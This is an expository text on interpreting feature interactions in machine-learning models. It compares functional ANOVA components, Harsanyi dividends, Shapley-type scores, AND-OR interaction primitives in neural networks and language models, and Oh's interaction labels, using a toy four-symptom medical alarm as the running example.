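### The alarm when each symptom is present half the time

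So far the baseline for the alarm has been a patient with no symptoms. Suppose instead that each of the four symptoms occurs in half of all patients, independently of the others. To find the components for a patient with all four, we fix more and more symptoms as present and average over the rest.

| Symptoms held at "present" | Average output | Sum of smaller components | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
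| none | 1/16 | none | 1/16 |
| one | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| two | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| three | 1/2 | 7/16 | 1/16 |
| four | 1 | 15/16 | 1/16 |

The 16 terms are one constant, four single-symptom components, six pairs, four triples and one group of four. Each equals 1/16, so they add up to the output of 1.

For other patients, each absent symptom reverses the sign of every component that contains it. If only confusion is missing, the eight components that include confusion are −1/16 and the other eight are +1/16, so they sum to 0, the correct output. The sign of a component therefore depends on whether the number of missing symptoms in its group is even or odd. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) confirms that whenever binary features are independent and present half the time, functional ANOVA coincides with the Fourier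 decomposition, which is built from such odd-and-even patterns.

With the symptom-free baseline, the fourth-order dividend is 1 and the other fifteen terms are 0. A reader would conclude from that list that only the combination of all four symptoms matters, but from the new list that every symptom and every group of symptoms matters equally. The variances seem to support the second conclusion, since the fourth-order component accounts for only 1/15 of the variation in the alarm's output.

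Both lists reproduce all 16 possible outputs, so both are valid, but they measure different things about fever. Fever's dividend is 0 because giving a healthy patient a fever never sets off the alarm. Its component is 1/16 because learning that a randomly chosen patient has a fever doubles the chance of an alarm from 1/16 to 1/8. Fever's SHAP values are nearly the same, at 1/4 with the first baseline and 15/64, or about 0.23, with the second.

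### When a score is a point on the surface

Dividends are always points on a component, but most software computes scores only up to some maximum order. These scores can be points on a component too. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model is a GAM of order n, its n-Shapley values of order n are exactly the heights of its components at the input in question. The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of the same order are then identical to them.

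The theorem holds only if the value function returns the actual prediction when no feature is masked and v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S. It also requires marginal masking, or independent features if masking is conditional. Bordt and von Luxburg tested it on a GAM they had trained on American census data about travel to work. The SHAP values for one feature, computed with a standard approximation, lay almost exactly on that feature's curve.

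The scores absorb any interactions in the model above the maximum order. An ordinary Shapley value includes a share of every interaction that involves its feature, so two people of the same age can receive different scores for age. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted these scores for a model that predicts income from ten features. At order one, the scores formed a cloud around a trend. The cloud became narrower at orders two and four, and at order ten it was a single curve.

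The alarm has order four, so its order-two scores are not points on any curve. With the symptom-free baseline, the k-SII of fever is −1/4 in a patient with all four symptoms and 0 in a patient who lacks only confusion. Both patients have a fever, so no function of fever alone could return both values. Users of a real black box usually don't know its order.

### Which question each score answers

Fumagalli and colleagues built a general classification from the correspondence between scores and components. A user first chooses whether to explain one prediction or the model's overall behaviour, and whether to examine a single feature, the joint effect of a group or an interaction. The user then determines the score by choosing a type of masking (fixed baseline, marginal or conditional) and how much of the higher-order components to include.

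Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish pure, partial and full effects by how much of the higher-order components they include. A pure interaction is the four-term difference for a pair with all other features masked, and a full interaction is the same difference with them all present. A partial interaction, such as the SII, averages the difference over contexts. The pure effect is the height of the pair's own surface. The full effect adds every larger component that contains the pair, and the partial effect adds a share of each.

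For a patient with all four symptoms, the interaction of fever and low blood pressure has at least six correct values:

| Masked symptoms are | Pure | Partial (SII) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| present half the time | 1/16 | 7/48 | 1/4 |

The first row gives the familiar values for the symptom-free baseline, from 0 for an otherwise healthy patient to 1 for one who already has the other two symptoms. The second row covers patients we don't know everything about. Only the pure effects are heights of a single surface, so someone who holds this section's view should read those and treat the others as sums over several surfaces.

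The distinction also matters for real models. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive. The word lowered the rating by itself and raised it in the sentence, apparently by weakening "bad" and strengthening "enjoyable". An explanation of what "but" does therefore has to specify which effect it describes.

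### One model, several sets of surfaces

A sceptic can object that there is no such thing as *the* surface. As soon as a model includes interactions, parts of a curve can move into a surface, or the reverse, without changing any output. *SCAN* (2026), which proposes a neural network made of such components, gives a short example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The left side has a rising curve for x₁ and the right side a falling one, but they are the same function.

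The problem also affects a smaller alarm that sounds when fever and low blood pressure are both present. We can write this alarm as two flat curves plus a surface that is 1 when both symptoms are present, or as two curves that each add 1 for their symptom plus a surface that subtracts 1 when at least one symptom is present. A reader of the first version would say that each symptom is useless without the other, while a reader of the second might conclude that either symptom is enough and the other is redundant.

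Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a remedy called purification, based on the principle that an interaction should contain only the variation that smaller groups of features cannot account for. Their algorithm starts from any table of interaction values. It subtracts each row's average from the table and adds it to the first feature's curve, then does the same with the columns and the second feature. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero, then moves each curve's average into the constant. With larger groups of features, it starts at the highest order and works down. The predictions never change, and the result is the functional ANOVA decomposition.

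For the small alarm, both versions give the same result when each symptom is present half the time. The constant is 1/4, each curve is 1/4 when its symptom is present and −1/4 when it is absent, and the surface is 1/4 when both symptoms are present or both are absent and −1/4 when only one is present. An alarm that sounds for either symptom has the same surface with the signs reversed. Lengerich and colleagues describe the interactions of AND and OR as identical, which is true of their pattern and strength but not their sign.

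Purification changed what trained models appeared to do. In a model of Californian house prices built from small decision trees, the interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this effect, which Lengerich and colleagues traced to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. They also re-examined an earlier study of whether random forests can find genetic interactions. Two of its artificial datasets were named "interaction only" and "synergistic", but their purified interactions were equally strong. They differed in the features' separate effects, which were three times as large in the "synergistic" dataset.

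The remedy makes the surfaces unique only for a given distribution of inputs, because the row and column averages depend on how common each value is. Suppose a hospital moves our four-symptom alarm, unaltered, to a ward where each symptom occurs in one patient in ten. For a patient with all four, the fourth-order component rises from 1/16 to 0.66 and each single-symptom component falls from 1/16 to 0.0009. In intensive care data, Lengerich and colleagues found that the curve relating a blood test to the risk of death also changed with the assumed distribution.

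They conclude that the right distribution is the true one, which is seldom known. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the distribution of the observed data instead. A defender of the view can add that every average effect refers to some population, in medicine as much as in machine learning, and that naming the population is not hard. This is reasonable, but it means the surface describes a model together with a population, so it can't be read off the model alone.

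### Features that occur together

Real symptoms are not independent, and dependence can make a purely additive model appear to contain an interaction. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + x₂, where the features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. If masking is conditional, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is 0.5x₁, so the curve for the first feature is 1.5x₁. By the same reasoning, the curve for the second is 1.5x₂. The two curves add up to more than the model's output, x₁ + x₂, so the pair component has to be −0.5(x₁ + x₂) to correct the total.

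Enouen and Liu call this a redundant interaction, because it arises from information that the features share, and contrast it with a synergistic one, such as that between the hour and the working day. Their real example is altitude and soil type in a model that predicts which trees cover a plot of land. Some soils occur only at certain altitudes, so the two features partly repeat each other. But correlation can't fully explain the interactions in that dataset, because single curves should have been enough if the interactions were merely redundant, as with x₁ + x₂. A GAM with single curves reached an accuracy of 72.4 per cent, against 80.4 for a neural network and 82.2 for a GAM with interactions.

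In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker generalised functional ANOVA to dependent features. His version requires each component to be uncorrelated, under the features' actual joint distribution, with every function that uses only some of that component's features. For x₁ + x₂ it correctly returns no interaction, because the curves x₁ and x₂ add up to the whole function. Ferrere and colleagues found an exact formula for this decomposition when all features are categories, such as colours or blood groups.

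Even this version isn't unique if some combinations never occur. Suppose no patient in the data has both fever and low blood pressure. A constant and two curves can then match the model's output for the three remaining combinations, whatever the model would do with the fourth. Ferrere and colleagues choose the simplest decomposition in such cases. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, they reproduced a classifier's outputs almost perfectly with single-feature curves. This is good evidence about how the classifier treats those mushrooms, but much weaker evidence about the classifier itself, which would return an output for any of the roughly 10¹⁴ possible combinations of features.

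Correlation also limits what a model can learn. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) argues that when inputs are strongly correlated, the data may not determine whether a relationship involves two features or three. The order a network learns is then arbitrary, and retraining it from a different random start may produce another. A user can still describe the trained network accurately, but shouldn't treat the order of its interactions as a discovery about patients.

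### Surfaces of three or more features

A curve can show the effect of one feature and a heatmap the effect of two, but nobody can plot a function of three continuous features on a page in the same way. One can draw a separate heatmap for each of several values of the third feature, but with four or five features the number of heatmaps becomes unmanageable. Bordt and von Luxburg instead split each higher-order component equally among its features and draw a bar for each feature. The bars show how much a feature takes part in interactions of each order, but they don't show the shape of the interaction, which on this view is its meaning. In their survey, Enouen and Liu concede that GAMs become less interpretable as the order grows.

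The usual reply is that high-order interactions are seldom necessary. For tabular data, Enouen and Liu cite several studies in which GAMs with single-feature curves and pairwise interactions were as accurate as the best black boxes. They recommend training a GAM on the same task and checking whether it matches the black box. If it does, a reader can rely on the low-order explanation.

Some models fail the test badly. In a network trained to classify poker hands, Ferrere and colleagues found that single-feature components explained 0.3 per cent of the variance, which makes sense because one card reveals very little about a hand. On photographs of 200 bird species, Enouen and Liu found that a standard image network was right 65.0 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent for a GAM limited to single patches of the image and 46.8 per cent for one that combined blocks of nine neighbouring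 patches. They infer that the network relies on higher-order or longer-range interactions, though they allow that a better-designed GAM might narrow the gap.

High-order components are also hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a function like a chessboard in several dimensions, which consists of a single interaction of known order. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but could not estimate it precisely, even with a million samples. With too few samples, the estimates included lower-order effects that did not exist.

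A function can be simple to describe and still have complicated components. The alarm's fourth-order component is easy to plot. It has just 16 values, and a short rule gives them all: 1/16 if the number of missing symptoms is even, and −1/16 if it is odd. But this rule is much harder to connect with the alarm than "it sounds when all four symptoms are present". Bordt and von Luxburg noticed something similar in classifiers that copy the majority label of the most similar past cases. These classifiers had interactions of very high order, although one can explain any of their decisions by showing the similar cases.

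### What a reader may say about the alarm

The surface for fever and low blood pressure has a definite meaning once the population is specified. If each symptom occurs independently in half of all patients, the alarm sounds for a quarter of those with both fever and low blood pressure. This is 1/16 more than the sum of the overall rate and the two symptoms' separate effects. The alarm rate is also 1/16 above the corresponding sum for patients with neither symptom, and 1/16 below it for patients with exactly one.

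The statement specifies its comparison, is true of the model and covers every combination of the two symptoms. The reader can also use it to predict how often the alarm will sound in any group of patients selected by those symptoms, as long as they come from the same population. But to predict the output for an individual whose pulse and mental state we know, the reader has to add up all 16 components.

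The interaction of +1/16 for patients with neither symptom needs to be read as carefully as Rosnow and Rosenthal's +0.5 for male patients. The alarm never sounds for patients with neither symptom, so the total for them must be 0. The interaction is positive only because the constant and the two curves add up to −1/16, and it has to cancel that amount. A reader can therefore say that fever doubles the rate of alarms in this population, but not that having neither symptom makes an alarm more likely.

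## The view that an interaction is a logical pattern used by the network

With a symptom-free baseline, one Harsanyi dividend, rather than 16 components, is enough to describe the alarm. That dividend expresses the rule that the alarm sounds when all four symptoms are present. Quanshi Zhang's group argues that trained neural networks can be described the same way. On this view, a large dividend is a logical pattern that the network uses, and the output for a given input is the sum of a few dozen such dividends.

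Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give the example "It is raining cats and dogs!" If a network has learned the idiom, the words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" together move its output towards the meaning "heavy rain", and masking any one of them removes the whole effect. They call this an AND interaction and measure it by the Harsanyi dividend of the four words. The output is usually the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer.

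Zhang's group uses the same formula we have used so far but makes a much stronger claim. Where someone who reads the score by its formula may say that the fourth-order difference is 0.8, the group would say that the network has a four-word phrase and uses it.

### Matching, sparsity and transfer

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, name three properties that would justify this view. Universal matching means the interactions reproduce the output for every masked version of the input. A ten-word input has 1,024 masked versions, and the output for each is v(∅) plus the dividends of all groups whose words are all unmasked. Sparsity means nearly all the dividends are close to zero, so a few large ones are enough to approximate those outputs. Transfer means the same groups have large dividends in other inputs of the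 same category. The researchers call interactions that meet these requirements interaction primitives.

A dividend counts as salient if its absolute value is more than 5 per cent of the largest one for that input. (Some of the group's experiments use 10 per cent, or a fraction of the average change in output.) Because the threshold is relative, the number of salient dividends doesn't measure how much the others contribute. If 50 of 1,024 dividends are salient, the other 974 could add up to almost 49 times the largest one. Ren and colleagues found that the strengths below the threshold fall roughly exponentially, which makes such a total unlikely, but a user still has to check how well the shortened list reproduces the outputs.

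### Why a network might need only a few patterns

Ren and colleagues proved that sparsity follows from three conditions:

1. No group of more than M features has an interaction, where M is smaller than the number of features.
2. The average output rises with the number of unmasked features.
3. The average output does not fall too steeply as features disappear. With m′ features left instead of m, the average gain over the baseline must be at least (m′/m)^p times as large, for some positive constant p.

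If p is 1, for example, an input with half its features hidden must keep at least half the gain on average. Together, the conditions describe a classifier that still works, but less confidently, when part of its input is hidden. They don't involve the network's architecture, and Ren and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task rather than the network's design.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, summarise the result as a limit on the number of salient interactions. The limit is proportional to n^ξ/τ, where n is the number of features, τ is the salience threshold, and ξ was usually between 1.9 and 2.2 in experiments. With 20 features, n² is 400, compared with more than a million possible groups.

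To check the conditions, Ren and colleagues chose ten words in each of 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and ran three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) on masked versions of the sentences. The second condition held for 85 to 90 per cent of the sentences, and p was about 0.9 to 1.5. The models had an average of 29 to 51 salient interactions per sentence, well below the calculated limits of 184 to 293. Sentences that violated the second condition averaged more, at 43 to 80, still a small part of the 1,024 possible interactions.

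The alarm violates two of the three conditions. Its only interaction involves all four features, and its average output drops from 1 to 0 as soon as one symptom is masked. Yet it is as sparse as a model can be. The conditions are therefore sufficient for sparsity but not necessary, and the proof doesn't guarantee sparsity for all-or-nothing rules like the alarm, which higher-order AND interactions describe best.

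The proof also allows for models that are not sparse. Suppose a model outputs +1 if the number of unmasked features is odd and −1 if it is even. The dividend of a group of s features then has size 2^s, and with ten features 386 of the 1,024 dividends pass the 5 per cent threshold, although a single Fourier coefficient would describe the same model. Random noise has a similar effect, because computing the dividend of s features means adding and subtracting 2^s outputs, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the variance of the dividend doubles with each feature added to the group.

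### Why the group added OR interactions

A more ordinary exception is redundancy. Ren and colleagues describe a network that recognises the sky if at least one of several patches is blue. With three patches a, b and c, the output is 1 unless all three are masked. The dividend of each single patch is 1 − 0 = 1. Each pair gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second patch adds nothing to the first. The triple gets 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = +1. Describing this simple rule takes seven AND terms:

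(a OR b OR c) = a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc

All seven terms have the same size, so no threshold can shorten the list. Ten patches would need 1,023 terms. In the three-patch case, a reader might also conclude from the triple's +1 that the network needs all three patches, although any one is enough.

In a technical note, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore introduced a second kind of term. An OR interaction contributes its effect whenever at least one member of the group is unmasked. Their example is a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", where either word makes the review negative. The formula is

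I_or(S) = − sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N without T)

where N is the set of all features. The Harsanyi dividend starts from an empty input and adds members of the group, while this formula starts from the full input and removes them. For the three blue patches it gives +1 for the triple and 0 for everything else, so one term replaces seven.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states exchanged. For example, the blue-sky term disappears only if patches a AND b AND c are masked. OR terms alone would therefore be just as awkward for the alarm, which would need fifteen of them, with +1 for each single symptom and each triple, and −1 for each pair and the group of four.

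### Splitting the output into two parts

A network may combine both kinds of pattern, so Li and Zhang divide its output for each masked input T into two parts:

v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + g(T)

v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − g(T)

The two parts add up to v(T) whatever the value of g(T). The software computes AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second. It then adjusts g(T) for every masked input to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the effects. The lasso, a statistical method, uses the same penalty to find regression models with few nonzero coefficients.

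Li and Zhang prove that the OR effects, like the Harsanyi dividends, are the only ones of their kind that reproduce every output. Neither uniqueness result extends to mixtures of the two, because a mixture has almost twice as many effects as outputs, so many different lists of effects fit perfectly. One example is the hostile review from the first section, where "bad" and "awful" each take the output to −2 and both together take it to −3.

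| Description | "bad" | "awful" | Both present (AND) | At least one present (OR) | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND terms only | −2 | −2 | +1 | 0 | 5 |
| First mixture | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Second mixture | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 3 |

Every row reproduces all the model's outputs. Minimising the total size rules out the AND-only description but leaves the mixtures tied. The AND interaction of the two words can therefore be +1, 0 or −1 for the same model, depending on the description. The alarm has only one smallest description, with a total size of 1.

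Chen and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a real network. They took BERT, a language model trained here to classify sentiment, and explained its output for one sentence twice, changing only the starting values of g(T). Just 21 per cent of the 100 strongest interactions were the same in both runs. The technical note recommends starting from zero, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't make them the only correct ones.

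Their remedy is to explain several networks at once. For each group of features, the new objective mainly penalises the largest effect found in any of the networks, so once one network has an interaction, finding it in the others adds little to the penalty. As a result, more of the interactions found are shared across networks. Chen and colleagues consider shared interactions more faithful, but since the method is designed to produce matching lists, the agreement is only weak evidence that the networks have learned the same patterns.

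The method also allows small errors, because noise in the output can itself produce interactions. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), the group's recent statement of the model, requires a match only within a set tolerance. Such errors matter most for large groups of features, as *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also warns. If each output is wrong by up to 1 per cent of the total change, a fourth-order dividend, which combines 16 outputs, can be wrong by up to 16 per cent of that change. At order ten, the possible error is more than ten times the total change.

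### Tests on trained networks

The group itself raised the most obvious objection in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, where Li and Zhang (2023) write that the dividend might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the numbers add up. They investigated this by running four tests on networks they had trained on noughts and crosses positions, wireless signals, images and three-dimensional shapes.

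The networks had about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. To test transfer between inputs, Li and Zhang collected the most frequent interactions in a category and measured what share of each input's salient interactions the collection covered. Collections of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent. The sign of an interaction was also fairly stable. On a scale from 0.5, where an interaction raises the score as often as it lowers it, to 1, where it always has the same sign, the average was usually above 0.8. In one network that recognised motorbikes, the light, front wheel and middle of the frame had a positive interaction in all five examples shown.

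The last test compared pairs of networks trained for the same task. Between 50 and 95 per cent of the salient interactions in one network were also salient in the other, and the strongest interactions had the highest overlap. For randomly chosen groups of features, the overlap was usually below 5 per cent.

The random comparison is weaker than it looks because it ignores order, the number of features in each group. Ten features form only 55 groups of one or two members, but 968 larger ones. If both networks mainly use single features and pairs, their lists will overlap far more than random lists, even if the networks have little else in common. Random groups of the same orders would have made a fairer test.

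The transfer tests also depend on features that keep their identity from one input to the next, such as the front wheel of a motorbike or the centre square in noughts and crosses. None of the four tests used text, where the third word of one sentence has no counterpart in another. For noughts and crosses, Li and Zhang analysed only winning positions with the same completed row, which makes transfer easier.

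Li and Zhang also looked for cases where the tests should fail. They gave some of the wireless training data random labels and, in another experiment, added noise to the signals. Both changes made the interactions transfer less well and their signs less consistent. They then recoloured bird photographs so that every bird was blue and every background red. Networks trained on these images relied much less on interactions between patches, apparently because colour alone was enough. These failures are good evidence for the view, since we could learn nothing about a particular network from a measure that found transferable patterns everywhere.

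Interactions also change during training in a way that matches an independent measurement, the gap between error on training data and error on new data. Ren, Zhang and colleagues followed image, text and shape classifiers from random initialisation, when medium-order interactions dominated. Training first removed most of these and left mainly low-order interactions. Later the order increased again, starting at about the time the gap began to grow. They interpret the later interactions as patterns the network has memorised that don't generalise.

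This finding seems to conflict with *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, by members of the same group, which reports that trained networks have strong low-order and high-order interactions but weak ones in between. But that paper uses "order" to mean the size of the context around a pair. The four-term difference for a pair in a given context is the sum of the dividends of all groups made up of the pair and zero or more features from the context. A pair can therefore interact strongly in a large context because of a few strong higher-order dividends, or because of many that each fall below the salience threshold.

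### Interactions shared by language models

In the most recent comparison, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied much larger networks, using open language models from BERT-Large to Qwen2.5-14B. They took 20 sentence openings from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and chose ten meaningful words in each to mask, leaving the other words in place. For each pair of models, they selected a next word that was likely under both and computed its log-odds for all 1,024 ways of masking the ten words. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign.

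Each prompt had 50 to 150 interactions. On average, the models shared 2 to 22 interactions per prediction and did not share 58 to 78. The shared interactions were stronger, involved fewer words and mostly raised the score. The positive and negative effects of the others largely cancelled out. As a result, shared interactions accounted for 61 to 77 per cent of the net score in pairs of more advanced models, including pairs from different developers. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns.

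The percentages leave out most of the cancellation. Suppose a model has two shared interactions of +3 each and twenty unshared ones, ten of +1 and ten of −0.8. The shared interactions account for 6 of the net score of 8, or 75 per cent, but only 6 of the total absolute size of 24, or 25 per cent. If the unshared interactions are noise, as Lou and colleagues believe, the net figure is better. But if they are real patterns with opposite effects, the models differ in most of what they do. The sparsity proof also gives its weakest limit when interactions of the same order almost completely cancel.

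The overlap could have other causes. The experimenters chose words to which both models gave a high probability, so something in the prompt had to favour those words in both models. Noise makes high-order dividends less stable than low-order ones, so we would expect shared interactions to involve fewer words even if the models used both kinds equally. The models were probably also trained on much of the same text. The ambiguity of the AND-OR split could instead hide similarities, because the method explained each model separately. With 20 prompts from each source, the study can't separate these influences, and Lou and colleagues call it preliminary.

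### What matching can and cannot support

Universal matching supports this view the least of the three properties, although it sounds the most impressive. It holds for any function, even a table of 1,024 random numbers, because the dividends are a rearrangement of the outputs. Chen and colleagues note that it also holds for any split into AND and OR parts. In the experiments with random labels and noisy inputs, the interactions still added up exactly to the output. Approximating all the outputs with a few dozen terms can fail, because that depends on sparsity.

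Sparsity is a finding about the network, since many functions aren't sparse, but the method also selects for sparsity. The method chooses the AND-OR split with the smallest total effects, and the same outputs can look sparse in one mathematical form and not in another. A short list of interactions is a good reason to prefer a description, but it isn't enough to show that the network uses those interactions to compute its output.

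The view therefore depends heavily on transfer. Suppose a second alarm also monitors a rash and sounds when at least four of the five symptoms are present. In a patient with the original four symptoms and no rash, the rash makes no difference because its actual value is the same as its baseline. For this patient, both alarms have exactly one interaction, the AND of the original four symptoms, with an effect of 1. But a patient with fever, low blood pressure, a fast pulse and a rash sets off only the second alarm.

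Comparing patients can reveal this difference, but masking a single patient's symptoms cannot, however perfectly the interactions match. For a patient with all five symptoms, the original alarm still has one interaction, while the second has an AND interaction of +1 for each of the five groups of four and −4 for the group of five. A pattern that recurs across many inputs is therefore much better evidence of a general rule than a perfect match on one.

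Even a pattern that recurs everywhere would describe the network's behaviour rather than its internal mechanism. The original alarm could be written as a chain of four checks, or as a program that counts the symptoms and compares the total with four. Both programs have the same interactions for every patient, although the second never tests for a particular combination. Ren, Zhang and colleagues accept part of this point. They say a nonzero effect means the network as a whole "must equivalently encode" an AND relationship, even if no neuron represents it. They also warn that a simpler model can match a network's outputs without using the same patterns.

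The warning applies to their own logical model, which is also a simpler model matched to the network's outputs. They answer that it matches those outputs on every masked input, stays short, and yields patterns that recur with stable signs. Most simplified models do less, and these results support the claim that the network behaves as if it used the patterns. Showing that the network computes them would require evidence from inside it, such as an experiment in which disabling a component removes one interaction and leaves the others unchanged.

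### Patterns without human concepts

The group calls interactions "symbolic concepts" in its early papers but prefers "primitive inference patterns" in later ones. Ren and colleagues say they "ignore cognitive issues" and ask only whether a small set of patterns can explain the network's scores. Chen and colleagues add that nobody can define a human concept mathematically. "Raining cats and dogs" therefore illustrates what an interaction could be. Nothing in the method makes the groups of inputs it finds correspond to idioms or other units of meaning.

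Some interpretations nevertheless go further than the formula. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, compare a language model's interactions for a question with and without a premise. In one example, the premise is that John and Mary are married, and the question, which includes the fact that James is John's son, is whose mother Mary is. They attribute the interactions without the premise to memory and some of the changes caused by the premise to reasoning. They also report that the model used many incorrect interactions even when its answer looked reasonable. The method measures how the interactions change, but "reasoning" is the researchers' name for some of those changes, and a person has to judge from the words in the group whether an interaction is incorrect.

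### What a reader may say about the alarm

On this view, a reader may say that for a patient with all four symptoms, the alarm behaves as if it used the single pattern "fever AND low blood pressure AND fast pulse AND confusion". The pattern adds 1 to the output when all four symptoms are left in place, and nothing when any of them is replaced by its healthy value.

A reader can use this sentence to predict all 16 masked outputs, which none of the order-two scores made possible. Because the list for the alarm is complete and has one entry, the reader can also say "only when all four are present". The fourth-order dividend alone would not justify that claim. For a real network, the list leaves out everything below the threshold, so the sentence also needs an error margin.

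To apply the rule to other patients, the reader has to find the same pattern in them, including patients with symptoms that the first one lacked. If the pattern appears in these patients too, "the alarm sounds only when all four symptoms are present" is a well-supported statement about the network's behaviour. The reader still doesn't know whether the network checks the symptoms one by one or counts them.

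## The view that a score needs further measurements before it can be put into words

A large dividend can show that a network behaves as if it used a pattern, but a single group's score may fit several patterns. Oh therefore calls for further measurements. The main evidence is a pair of models that follow opposite rules but receive the same score.

### Two rules with the same score

Oh's example uses two numerical inputs with a threshold, but fever and low blood pressure can replace them. Suppose each symptom occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other, and masking a symptom means averaging over patients with and without it.

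One alarm sounds for either symptom (an OR), and the patient has both. With both symptoms masked, the average output is 0.75, because three of the four possible combinations set off the alarm. With one or both visible, the output is 1. The interaction is

v(both) − v(fever) − v(pressure) + v(∅) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25

Another alarm needs both symptoms (an AND), and the patient has a fever but normal blood pressure. With both features masked, the average output is 0.25. With only the fever visible it is 0.5, because half of all patients have low blood pressure. Once the normal blood pressure is visible, the output is 0 with or without the fever. The interaction is

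0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

The fever does not affect whether either patient's alarm sounds. The OR alarm sounds because low blood pressure is enough to trigger it, and the AND alarm stays silent because the patient's blood pressure is normal. A nurse would have to treat both symptoms to silence the OR alarm, whereas the AND alarm would sound if the patient's blood pressure fell.

The other scores for fever don't help, because in both cases fever adds 0.25 by itself and has a SHAP value of 0.125. Only the scores for blood pressure differ. By itself, blood pressure adds 0.25 in the OR case and subtracts 0.25 in the AND case.

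With three features, opposite rules can give the same score even for the same input. The three blue patches have a dividend of +1 whether any one of them is enough for the network or all three are required.

### Four inputs and six labels

Oh's remedy is to describe each feature separately, by comparing the case to be explained with a background case from the training data. The method runs the model on four inputs:

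1. the case itself
2. the case with the feature's value replaced by the background value
3. the background case with only the feature's value taken from the case
4. the background case itself

The standalone effect is the output for input 3 minus the output for input 4. The in-context effect is output 1 minus output 2, and the effect of the remaining features is output 2 minus output 4. Oh averages each effect over 100 or 200 background cases. The interaction is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect, so it measures how the feature interacts with all the others combined.

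For fever, the two alarms give:

| | Standalone | In context | Remaining features | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both symptoms present | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| AND, blood pressure normal | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The effect of the remaining features is the only column that differs. Oh's rules use it to choose between the last two of six labels. The first rule that fits determines the label:

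1. *Inactive*: the standalone and in-context effects are both too small to matter.
2. *Standalone*: the interaction is small, so the feature acts in the same way alone and in context.
3. *Reversed*: the standalone and in-context effects both matter and have opposite signs.
4. *Amplified*: the in-context effect is larger than the standalone effect.
5. *Redundant*: the context weakens the feature's effect, and the remaining features move the output in the same direction by at least half the size of the interaction.
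6. *Gated*: the context weakens the feature's effect without replacing it.

An effect is too small to matter if it doesn't exceed a threshold, by default a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's outputs. An interaction also counts as small if it is at most a tenth of the larger of the two effects. Fever is redundant in the OR alarm because the remaining features contribute 0.25 and the rule requires only 0.125. In the AND alarm, the contribution of those features is negative, so fever is gated.

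The labels also distinguish the two rules for the blue sky, if the baseline is an image with all three patches masked. If any one patch is enough, each patch adds 1 alone and 0 in context, so it is labeled redundant. If all three are required, each patch adds 0 alone and 1 in context, so it is labeled amplified.

But a feature can be labeled "gated" when its effect falls only from 100 to 85, although most readers would take the label to mean that something had switched the feature off. Readers therefore need to see the standalone and in-context effects next to the label.

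### How well the labels work

Oh trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on functions with known logic, then checked whether each method correctly identified how one feature was acting. One method used only the feature's own k-SII score and its pair score with its partner. It labelled almost all the standalone, amplified and reversed cases correctly but none of the redundant or gated ones, and was right in 49 to 50 per cent of cases overall. Oh's labels were right in 86 to 88 per cent of cases.

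The difference looks larger than it is because the k-SII method scored zero on both kinds of case, which together made up half of the test. A method that always answered "redundant" would have been right about every redundant case, so the zero means that k-SII gave neither label. Guessing at random between the two labels would have raised its accuracy to about 75 per cent and reduced the advantage of Oh's labels from 37 percentage points to about 12.

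The advantage also does not depend on the four inputs. Oh applied the rules to k-SII scores as well, replacing the remaining-feature effect with the summed scores of all other features. Accuracy was 84 to 86 per cent with the original rule for redundancy and 88 to 91 per cent with a simpler rule that checks only the direction of that effect. The Shapley scores therefore contain the missing information, but a reader has to combine several of them to find it.

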